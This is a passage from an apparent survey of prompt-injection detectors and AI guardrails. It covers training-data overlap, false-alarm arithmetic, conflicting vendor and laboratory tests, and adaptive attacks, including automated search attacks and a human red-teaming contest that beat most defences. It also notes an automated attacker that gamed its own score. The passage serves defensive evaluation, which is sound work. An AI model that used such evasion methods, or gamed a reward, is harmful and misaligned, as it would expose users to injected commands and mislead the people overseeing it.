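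Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and real web pages and long documents are messier. Liu also chose where to place the attacks on τ-bench, and placing them in product reviews or sellers' messages might have improved other detectors' results. All the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would evade it more often, so the detection rates are upper limits. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker. The study includes no commercial services. Liu used Anthropic's Claude to write the code and draft the paper, and has published the scripts and scores so that others can check the results.

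### What the detectors had seen before

When a detector does well on one benchmark and badly on another, researchers usually suspect that its training data overlaps with the first benchmark's test data. Liu could check this only for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, because the other detectors' developers don't publish enough about their training data.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 BIPIA texts, including complete emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Of the 75 text attacks in the training half, 65 appear word for word in PIGuard's data, as do 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. None of the test-half attacks appear there. Liu measured a detection rate of 95.1% on the test half alone, compared with 97.9% on both halves together, so memorised attacks explain little of the score. However, the two halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA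 inserts them into the same kinds of document. Training on one half and testing on the other is normal, but it measures how well a detector finds attacks similar to those in its training data.

A second comparison tests whether PIGuard detects attacks better when it has seen their wording in training. Its developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put the attacks into τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Having seen the wording gave it no visible advantage, although nine attacks are too few to rule out a small one. Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and that training data shared no attack text with any of the benchmarks in the audit.

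Liu concludes from this that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The PIGuard evidence supports this well, but the evidence from other detectors is less clear. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, according to its documentation, yet it caught only 20% of the attacks in AgentDojo. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69%, although its documentation mentions no such training. Wolf Defender's strong results also need some caution, because its developers evaluated it on material derived from AgentDojo and have not published its training data.

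A search for identical text can miss much of the overlap between test and training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a guardrail of the same name, reports the developers' own audit of this overlap. In one test set of Russian prompt injections, 27.1% of the items overlapped with the training data. The figure was 0.07% for an English test set translated from the same original items. The content was largely the same, but the software only compared strings of words. The overlap for Aegis-2.0, a public set of prompts for testing content filters, was 21.3%.

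Developers also can't see everything their detectors have learned from. Most detectors start from a general model that another company trained on a huge amount of web text. *Gate AI* says this text almost certainly includes public injection datasets such as BIPIA. This inference is plausible, but nobody measured it. Liu could rule out prior exposure to AgentDojo for one of the judges, the Llama model, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo appeared.

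A detector can also score well on a benchmark without having seen any of its test items, by recognising where each text comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows this with 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. A classifier that recognises a text's source from its formatting can therefore label much of the benchmark correctly. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset from such activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

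Fomin's remedy is to train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they came from different ones. Several standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their sources, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap. These were Fomin's own classifiers, not released products, so the result mainly concerns how developers build and test detectors, but it also helps to explain Liu's results.

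### New prompts and other tests

If public datasets overstate how well detectors work, detectors should score lower on newly written attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen users' prompts for harmful requests and jailbreaks. Detecting injections in tool output is a different task, but developers build and test models for both in much the same way. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as legitimate work, such as academic research or a corporate security test. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones.

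These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, so they depend on the share of harmless prompts, which was more than a third in the public set and about 7% in the new one. A model that lets too many harmful prompts through would therefore score lower on the new set even if it caught the same proportion of them. This explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

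The labels are a bigger concern. The new set has a category of borderline prompts, including a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. Young evidently counted letting most of these prompts through as a failure, though many reviewers would want a chatbot to answer the chemicals question. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they differ from the public ones in difficulty as well as novelty. The margin of error for 145 prompts is about eight percentage points, which is small compared with the fall. The paper has some careless errors, such as a list of sources that adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. Young suspects that the developers trained on the public prompts but accepts that the data cannot prove it.

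Young suggests that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The recommendation is weak because the model's accuracy was already low. Across the whole test, it caught half of the harmful prompts and flagged 34% of the harmless ones. In about 11% of cases, it apparently answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and once wrote a complete fake news article.

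Another approach is to keep the detector fixed and change the test. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts and then ran each one on four tests without further changes. At a 1% false-positive rate, one based on DeBERTa had these detection rates:

- 74% on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data
- 34% on harmful requests from a new source, mixed with ordinary instructions
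- 35% on injections mixed with the deliberately suspicious-looking harmless texts of NotInject
- 10% on a larger benchmark of ordinary injections

The first figure is rough because that test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate meant no false alarms. The third is an average over three training runs that differed widely. A simple model that counts words and word pairs had the best overall score of any detector on the NotInject test, but it did worse than the larger models on two of the other three tests.

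Akinrele and Gowda also tested ProtectAI v2 as part of the LLM Guard toolkit, without retraining it. On the NotInject test, it detected none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On the benchmark of ordinary injections, it detected 33% at a 5% false-positive rate, slightly more than any detector they had trained themselves. A vendor could truthfully report either result, depending on which test it chose.

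They suspect that poor calibration, meaning scores that do not match real probabilities, causes much of the weakness at low false-positive rates. They suggest temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's scores by one factor. This can make a threshold chosen in advance more reliable, but it cannot improve the detection rates above, because the detection rate at a given false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, which rescaling does not change.

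Shire and Kim (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *PIDS-Bench* by testing detectors on harmless prompts about security topics, collected from public sources. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim also trained three kinds of detector, five times each, and tried every threshold. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the harmless prompts. At their most favourable settings, the detectors still flagged between 23% and 28% of these prompts.

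Shire and Kim also tested a common fix, adding suspicious-looking harmless examples to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples that they had put together for the benchmark, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public sources remained, however many examples they added. Li and Liu's method, which improved results on NotInject, could have the same limit, but Shire and Kim did not test it. Nor did they test whether adding examples from the same public sources would have helped. Their prompts were meant to be difficult, so the false-positive rate of one third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It may be closer to the rate at a security company, whose staff often write about attacks.

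### From rates to a working day

The earlier inbox example, in which ten of a company's 100,000 daily messages were attacks, used invented rates. If the messages are tool outputs and the detector catches 82% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, the daily result is:

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.82 = 8.2, so about 8, with 2 missed
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000

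Only about one alert in 123 is a real attack. At one minute per alert, a person would need nearly 17 hours a day to check them all.

At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but that doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.88%. A detector with that rate would have a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 339 independent outputs, and would give the company about 880 false alarms a day. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless outputs, or 700 a day at the same volume. To have no more false alarms than real detections, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 37,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm, and Liu's two agent benchmarks together provide only 1,872.

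Suppose an agent reads ten harmless tool outputs to complete a task, the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, and any flag stops the task. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm stops the task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Liu's data allow a rough check of the assumption that false alarms are independent. AgentDojo tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. Sentinel v2 flagged 2.1% of the harmless outputs, so independent errors would stop about 7.2% of tasks, which matches the share Liu observed. The formula overestimates this share for detectors with many false alarms. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which would stop about 70% of tasks if errors were independent. It stopped 59.8%, partly because tasks vary in length and partly because several of its false alarms fell in the same task.

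The assumption that false alarms are independent works poorly when people repeat their tasks, because a detector that flags the confirmation of a changed password today will flag the same message tomorrow. A 9.6% failure rate could therefore mean that most tasks always work and a few always fail. The company can find those few before it switches the detector on by running its own harmless tool outputs through it, without collecting any attacks.

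## Commercial products and who tests them

Liu tested free detectors, but many companies would rather pay a vendor to run and update protection for an email assistant. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a market list last updated in November 2026, has 17 products. Twelve are commercial or cloud services, and five are open source or have an open-source edition. All 17 have a lab status of "pending".

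### What is for sale

The three largest cloud companies sell guardrails that an application calls over the internet, sending a text and getting back a verdict. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields looks for attacks in users' prompts and for indirect prompt injection in documents. For some agents it can also scan tool output, which is what the email assistant needs, but this feature is still in preview. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails detects prompt attacks and also filters harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. Google's Model Armor does much the same, adds a check for malicious links and works with any company's model.

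Cloudflare and Akamai sell "firewalls for AI" that inspect traffic on its way to an application. These suit a public chatbot, where the attacker is usually the person typing. They are less suited to the email assistant, because a hostile email arrives through the mail tool and bypasses the firewall unless the developer also sends tool output through it. Fortinet sells a gateway that customers run themselves and that also checks an agent's calls to its tools.

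Some specialist products cover more of what an agent does. Lakera Guard, for example, checks prompts, answers, tool calls, tool output and the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool is for. Lasso Security says its newest engine took under five milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor in the company's own benchmark.

Larger security companies have bought several of the specialists. Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails, SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and F5 announced in September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI. A new owner can rename a product, merge it with others or replace the model inside it, so an old test result may describe a product that is no longer sold. Developers can also stop maintaining open-source products. LLM Guard's developers archived it in July 2026, and Vigil has had no new code since January 2024.

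The filters themselves are cheap. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* gives prices of $0.38 per million characters for Azure, $0.15 per million characters for Bedrock and $0.10 per million tokens for Model Armor. Assuming four characters per token, a company that checks 100,000 emails a day, each 2,000 characters long, would pay about $76 a day for Azure, $30 for Bedrock or $5 for Model Armor. Paying people to review a thousand false alarms would cost far more, so buyers should care more about error rates than prices.

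### Why published comparisons conflict

Wavestone, a consultancy, ran two tests. In the first, it sent a public set of prompts, a third of them malicious, to nine products in their default configuration. The three cloud services all had an F1 score above 80%. Azure flagged none of the harmless prompts, and Bedrock blocked the most malicious ones. In the second, Wavestone used Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming tool, to attack the three cloud services with prompt injections and jailbreaks, most of them meant to elicit harmful content or breach privacy. Each service blocked between 95% and 97% of these attacks.

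GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* gives a very different impression. GuardionAI's own product, ModernGuard, came first, detecting 84.6% of attacks. Azure detected 27.9%, Google 10.7% and Amazon 5.7%. Lakera Guard and three other products are ranked fifth to eighth, but no results are listed for them.

ModernGuard also flagged 16.3% of the harmless prompts, while the cloud services flagged between 0.3% and 4.7%. In the imagined inbox of 100,000 daily messages, that rate would mean about 16,300 false alarms a day. GuardionAI does not show how many attacks the other services would catch if their thresholds allowed as many false alarms, so part of ModernGuard's lead may come from a lower threshold.

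The ranking uses F1, which has the same weakness here as in Mozilla.ai's comparison. The published rates imply that about 59% of the test prompts were attacks. A detector that flagged every prompt would therefore have an F1 of 0.74 and rank second, ahead of Azure at 0.43.

Sensitivity settings probably explain little of the gap between the two testers' results. GuardionAI used medium to medium-high settings, and Wavestone found that even the lowest settings of Bedrock and Model Armor blocked most of Promptfoo's attacks.

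The choice of filters may matter more. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Wavestone used default configurations, and many of its attacks asked for harmful content. If a jailbreak asks for a violent text and a filter for violent content blocks it, a test of the whole product counts this as a success even though no filter detected the jailbreak. Wavestone also ran the filters around a working language model and does not say whether a refusal by the model itself counted as a block. If it did, the filters' scores include refusals that came from the model's own training.

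GuardionAI also used different attacks: single prompts, conversations that escalate over several turns, and a program called TAP that rewrites an attack after seeing the model's response. Escalating conversations start with harmless messages, and GuardionAI does not explain how it labelled these. If it labelled them as attacks, a filter would lose points for rightly letting them through.

Among the testers, GuardionAI sells the product that won. Wavestone had no product in the comparison, but it recommends configuring guardrails for each use, which is work that consultancies sell.

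Some of Wavestone's other results seem to come from setup problems. Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, and LLM Guard flagged none. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers use to program their own rules, so its default configuration is a poor guide to how well a finished system would work.

### A vendor relabels the test

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with three competitors in April 2026. They took 1,018 prompts labelled malicious or harmful from eight public datasets. After reviewing each prompt by hand, they relabelled 166 as acceptable and used these as the harmless part of the test.

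| Product | Attacks caught (of 852) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |

DKnownAI Guard had the fewest false alarms by a single prompt, letting through 150 of the 166 harmless prompts while Amazon's product let through 149. It caught ten more of the 852 attacks than Lakera Guard did. Differences this small could easily disappear if someone else labelled the prompts. The company that makes DKnownAI Guard decided which prompts should be blocked, and its reviewers probably share its developers' idea of an attack. Li and colleagues do report that the prompts were labelled before the products returned their results.

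The testers also chose what counted as a block. They counted an Azure result if any harmful category had a severity above zero, which tends to raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. They counted a Lakera Guard result only if it was high-confidence, which tends to lower both. A buyer who set the two products differently could get a different ranking.

The paper gives no separate result for indirect injection, although its title describes a test for agents and Li and colleagues list indirect injection and tool abuse among the threats. Several of the datasets consist largely of requests for harmful content, which a filter for hate speech or pornography could flag. The harmless prompts are all borderline cases from collections of attacks, as Li and colleagues point out, so the false-positive rates are a poor guide to false positives on ordinary mail.

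DeepKeep (2026) also came first in its own benchmark, published in July. It reports F1 scores approaching 0.98 for detecting injections, with test prompts translated into 12 languages besides English. The named competitors were open-source products from Meta and Nvidia, so the result does not show how DeepKeep compares with other commercial services. Vendors have little reason to publish tests they don't win, so even honest vendor comparisons would mostly show the publisher winning.

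### Palit and Woods's benchmark

Palit and Woods (2025), two University of Edinburgh researchers with no product in the test, tried to produce a better evaluation. They wrote in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* that nobody had formally evaluated the tools sold to protect language models. This was slightly overstated by the time they published, since Li and Liu had already included Lakera Guard in their 2024 tests, but it fairly described the market as a whole.

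The researchers found 13 products, nine of them proprietary, and asked vendors for trial or limited access where needed. Only four of the nine proprietary products had a free trial, and several vendors did not respond. The published results cover seven products, including three proprietary ones: Lakera Guard, Azure Prompt Shield and Calypso AI Moderator. Larger security companies have since acquired at least three of the nine proprietary products.

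The benchmark has 500 prompts, of which 379 are malicious. Palit and Woods wrote some of the attacks by hand and produced the rest with the tools HouYi, Garak and PromptMap. Many target one of four imaginary applications, such as a finance chatbot with access to bank details. Palit and Woods ran the prompts once alone and once with the application's system prompt in front.

| Product | Caught, prompt alone | Harmless flagged, prompt alone | Caught, with system prompt | Harmless flagged, with system prompt |
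|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |

Adding the system prompt helped Lakera Guard catch more attacks but more than doubled its false alarms. With the prompt added, LLM Guard caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. Developers therefore need to test a product on text in the form their application will send, because even a short system prompt can change what the product flags.

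Given the prompt alone, all three proprietary products caught a larger share of the attacks in Deepset, an older public dataset, than in Palit and Woods's own benchmark. Lakera Guard caught 70.7% of the Deepset attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts. Palit and Woods suggest that these attacks are simpler and that vendors may have trained on them. Palit and Woods also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge. It caught 94% of the attacks in their benchmark but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts, or 86% when they added the system prompt. That model is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about judges built on current models.

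Azure's detection rate varied widely with the source of the attacks. With the system prompt in place, it caught 88% of the attacks from Garak and 12% of those from PromptMap. The product and settings were the same, and the researchers had no stake in the outcome. The groups of attacks are small, and Palit and Woods warn about low statistical power, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A tester who used only one of these tools would have judged Azure either effective or useless, depending on which one they chose.

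Azure appears in all four comparisons, so its results show how much the method matters.

| Tester | What could count as a catch | Azure's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wavestone | A block in the default configuration | 95–97% (range for three services) |
| Li and colleagues | The attack filter or any content filter | 83.9% |
| Palit and Woods | Prompt Shield alone | 36.4–48.0% |
| GuardionAI | Injection and jailbreak filters alone | 27.9% |

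The two low results come from tests of the attack filters alone. This fits the idea that content filters explain much of why the other two results were higher, but it does not prove it, because the prompts also differed. None of the four testers ran the same prompts with the content filters on and then off, which could settle the question.

The low figures are the better guide for the email assistant, because an email telling it to forward last month's invoices contains no hatred, violence or pornography for a content filter to detect. They are still only a rough guide, since none of the four testers gave a separate result for attacks hidden in tool output.

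Palit and Woods concede that they took inspiration for their attacks from ones researchers had invented, which may not resemble what criminals send. They also lacked the money and influence to get every vendor to take part, and suggested that an organisation such as MITRE, which already evaluates other security products, could run the tests.

### Laboratories enter the market

Two commercial laboratories announced tests in 2026. SecureIQLab, in Austin, Texas, wrote its test plan to follow the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body that sets standards for testing security products. The rules require a laboratory to notify vendors publicly, disclose its funding and treat all products equally, but they do not guarantee that the test is good.

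SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out 32 scenarios. Eight cover the model's inputs, 13 its outputs, three the documents an application retrieves, and eight false alarms. The false-alarm scenarios are sensible and include security training material that discusses prompt injection, and 16-digit numbers that are not payment cards. Only about five of the 32 deal with injection itself. Others cover floods of requests, oversized prompts and invented citations, so a product could do well overall and still be poor at stopping hostile email.

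SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, and 25% for one that it logs but lets through. Giving some credit for logs is reasonable because they help a company investigate, but it means the score is not a detection rate. A product could score 75% by blocking every attack and logging none, or by blocking and logging three quarters of them and missing the rest.

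SecureIQLab pays for the test itself and says that taking part does not affect a vendor's score, but it sells the right to use the results in marketing. Vendors with good results are the most likely to buy that right, which gives a laboratory some reason to design tests that many products pass. In one example of such marketing, Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* advertises a score of 99.07% in a SecureIQLab test of ordinary cloud firewalls and says the company "crushed" the next vendor by nearly 20 points.

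The public plan gives vendors the objective of every scenario but not the prompts. Vendors confirm their configuration before the test, see preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. SecureIQLab limits retests to confirmed configuration errors. A vendor cannot withdraw merely because its results are bad, and if SecureIQLab accepts a withdrawal after testing, the final report lists the product as "Tested, not published". These rules improve on the situation Palit and Woods faced, where vendors could simply not answer.

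SecureIQLab's test plan lists 18 products under consideration, including DeepKeep, Google's Model Armor and Check Point's Lakera. It omits Amazon's and Microsoft's guardrails, so the test would not settle the argument about them. It also excludes stand-alone firewalls for agents. The company planned to publish results on 20 July 2026 but does not seem to have done so.

SecureIQLab has published results from a related test, *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks*, which covers 12 cloud products that protect websites and their programming interfaces. Nine scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. With so many perfect scores, the test was probably too easy to tell the products apart. It included only 35 harmless prompts for language models, so a product that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 8%, by the same reasoning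 as for Horizon-Labs above.

NSS Labs, the other laboratory, tests what it calls AI protection systems, which NSS Labs defines as products that operate outside the model, application or agent they protect. In April 2026 NSS Labs (2026) released a methodology with eight areas:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their tools
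- logging and auditing
- speed and capacity
- use with different models

The programme runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations, far more than any of the comparisons above. This number is less useful than it seems if most of the variations are small changes to the same few attacks. Vendors do not see all the test cases beforehand, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test, but they could comment on the methodology until 15 May.

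NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor documents publicly, and says it does not aim to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, since a prompt filter should not fail for lacking a feature its vendor never offered. But two products can get good reports based on different tests, so buyers will need to check which areas each report covers.

The funding is less clear than at SecureIQLab. The announcement names Keysight Technologies, which has expertise in building test environments, as lead partner but does not say who pays. A month earlier, NSS Labs had published a white paper on testing guardrails with support from F5, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). All three sell guardrails. They know the products and their weaknesses well, so their advice is valuable, but companies that help to define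 a good test can favour what they already do well. NSS Labs does not appear to have published any product results yet.

Independent tests also take time. SecureIQLab's plan allowed nearly four months from start to publication, and vendors can update a cloud service many times in that time. Ahmed Garhy, SecureIQLab's vice-president of engineering, told CIO Influence that a platform relying on static test scripts "will fall behind before results are published". He was promoting a SecureIQLab product that generates new scenarios with AI, but his criticism also applies to at least the automated scripts that his company's test plan uses alongside manual attacks.

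### What maturity frameworks measure

A company can also judge its defences against maturity frameworks and standards, but most of these, like the OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance schemes described earlier, grade the organisation rather than the defences themselves. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements that cover an AI system from design to retirement. None of these sets a minimum detection rate for prompt injection.

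Product rankings can have the same focus. CNews' *Защита ИИ в корпоративной среде (AI Firewall/AI Secure Gateway) 2026* (2026), a Russian trade-press comparison of AI firewalls, awards points for protective functions, logging, performance and support. Its criteria include whether a product can update offline and how fast support responds to critical incidents. These criteria are of practical use to a bank or a ministry, but a product can have every function on the list and perform each one badly.

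In SecureIQLab's test of web protection, nine of 12 products had perfect scores against prompt injection, yet their scores for readiness to run AI security in daily operation ranged from 100% to zero. SecureIQLab concludes that companies have a bigger problem with deployment and governance than with detection. That conclusion depends on the injection test being hard enough, which is doubtful when so many products had perfect scores.

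Process still matters, because a company with no logs will not find out that its detector failed, and one with nobody responsible for the email assistant may leave a broken filter in place for months. Under NIST's framework, organisations are also expected to measure their systems, so it covers effectiveness as well as process, but they choose the test. A company that protects its assistant with Azure could record a detection rate of 28% or 97%, depending on whose test it copied, and satisfy the requirement either way.

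## Tests in which the attacker adapts

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attack sets, but a real attacker can adapt to the defence. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, machine-learning researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if he knows the defence, while security researchers use the word for one who refines his attack over repeated attempts. Strong tests give the attacker both knowledge of the defence and repeated attempts.

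Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military cryptography in 1883, security researchers have assumed that the attacker knows the defence. That assumption is realistic here, because anyone can download several of the detectors described earlier.

### Eight defences on small models

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of this kind and covered eight defences. Three were detectors, four changed the text that the model received, and one trained the model further on examples of attacks it had resisted. The test used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. In half, the injected text was an instruction to do something harmful straight away, such as making a payment, and in the rest it was an instruction to collect private data and send it to the attacker.

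For each defence, software searched for a string of characters that, when added to the attack, would make it work. The software had full access to the weights of the agent's model and of any detector. The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence, on both agents tested. Without any defence, one of these agents, built on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, had obeyed only 9% of the original attacks.

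ProtectAI's detector flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. Attacks that stole data needed two steps and succeeded less often than attacks that did direct harm, with average success rates of 57% and 68% compared with 87% and 90%. The software had optimised only the first step, so the lower rates probably understate what a more careful attacker could do.

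Zhan and colleagues tested small, already dated models, and no outsider has the weights of a commercial model such as GPT-5. They also tested each defence alone and did not measure its effect on harmless work. The study is good evidence that a detector's score on fixed attacks can collapse when the attacker adapts, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to a current commercial assistant.

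### Twelve published defences

A broader test followed in October 2025, and the USENIX Security conference published it in 2026. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the defences were of four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that software has optimised against jailbreaks.
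- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Detectors.** These were ProtectAI's second detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secrets.** DataSentinel and MELON rely on a hidden key or a hidden second run, as described earlier.

Each automated attacker repeatedly proposed an attack, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to propose new ones. In one version, the attacking model also learned from its scores, over 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Another version, which Nasr and colleagues call the search attack, could make up to 800 queries for each scenario and attacked the agent defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, which was sensible because one automated attacker had learned to raise its score without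 achieving its goal.

Most of the defences failed almost completely. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with the search attack. The learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report success rates as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with the search attack.

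The 1% matches their result for Spotlighting with the MetaSecAlign model. Across the four models they tested, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences 0% to 28% of the time. The table shows how the defences did with two more widely used models. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
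|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini was at most 81% with any defence, so the paper's headline figure of more than 90% against most defences describes the other models better. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They also conclude that prompting defences add no protection, but Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop may be due to chance, because the search attack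 varies a lot between runs and each scenario was run only once.

Three of the detectors let the search attack succeed in at least 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard limited it to 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks so much harmless work will also block some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a tolerable false-positive rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes another defence, uses a stricter standard, under which the defence also fails if it catches the injection but the agent then doesn't finish the user's task.

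MELON did well against fixed attacks but badly against the search attack. With a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of it.

The DataSentinel result is more worrying because it shows that a defence can pass its developers' own adaptive tests and still have a serious weakness. The developers reported that DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the attacks in those tests. The learning attacker, however, switched the protected model from its assigned task to another, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

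The researchers tested most defences one at a time. The main exception was the MetaSecAlign model, which they also ran behind each detector. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against the model alone, 95% with Prompt Guard 2 added, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Combining defences therefore helped in some cases, but the agent was still far from safe against this attacker.

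### People and software

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that a tool would return to the agent. They saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls and whether the attack had worked, but they did not know the model's real name or whether it had a defence.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many participants tried each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack, which was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual.

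With MELON in place, between 0.0% and 2.4% of individual submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A company that saw only this rate might think its assistant was fairly safe, even though the participants had together beaten the defence in every scenario.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

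1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a filter misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting past it in 20 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss only about one attack in 2,000.

Getting past the filter may not be enough, because the model still has to act on the injected text. If it acts on 60% of the attacks that reach it, p falls to 3% and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to 46%. But even when the success rate is very low, some attacks can be likely to succeed if many people try. At 0.4% per submission, the rate for one model protected by MELON in the competition, 500 independent submissions would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

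Real attempts are often not independent, which can make the formula wrong in either direction. It gives too high a figure if the attacker keeps sending the same message. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so twenty copies are usually no more likely to succeed than one. The figure can also be too high if the attacker sends small variations on one idea and the filter recognises the idea. The formula gives too low a figure if the attacker learns from failed attempts, because p then rises over the course of the attack.

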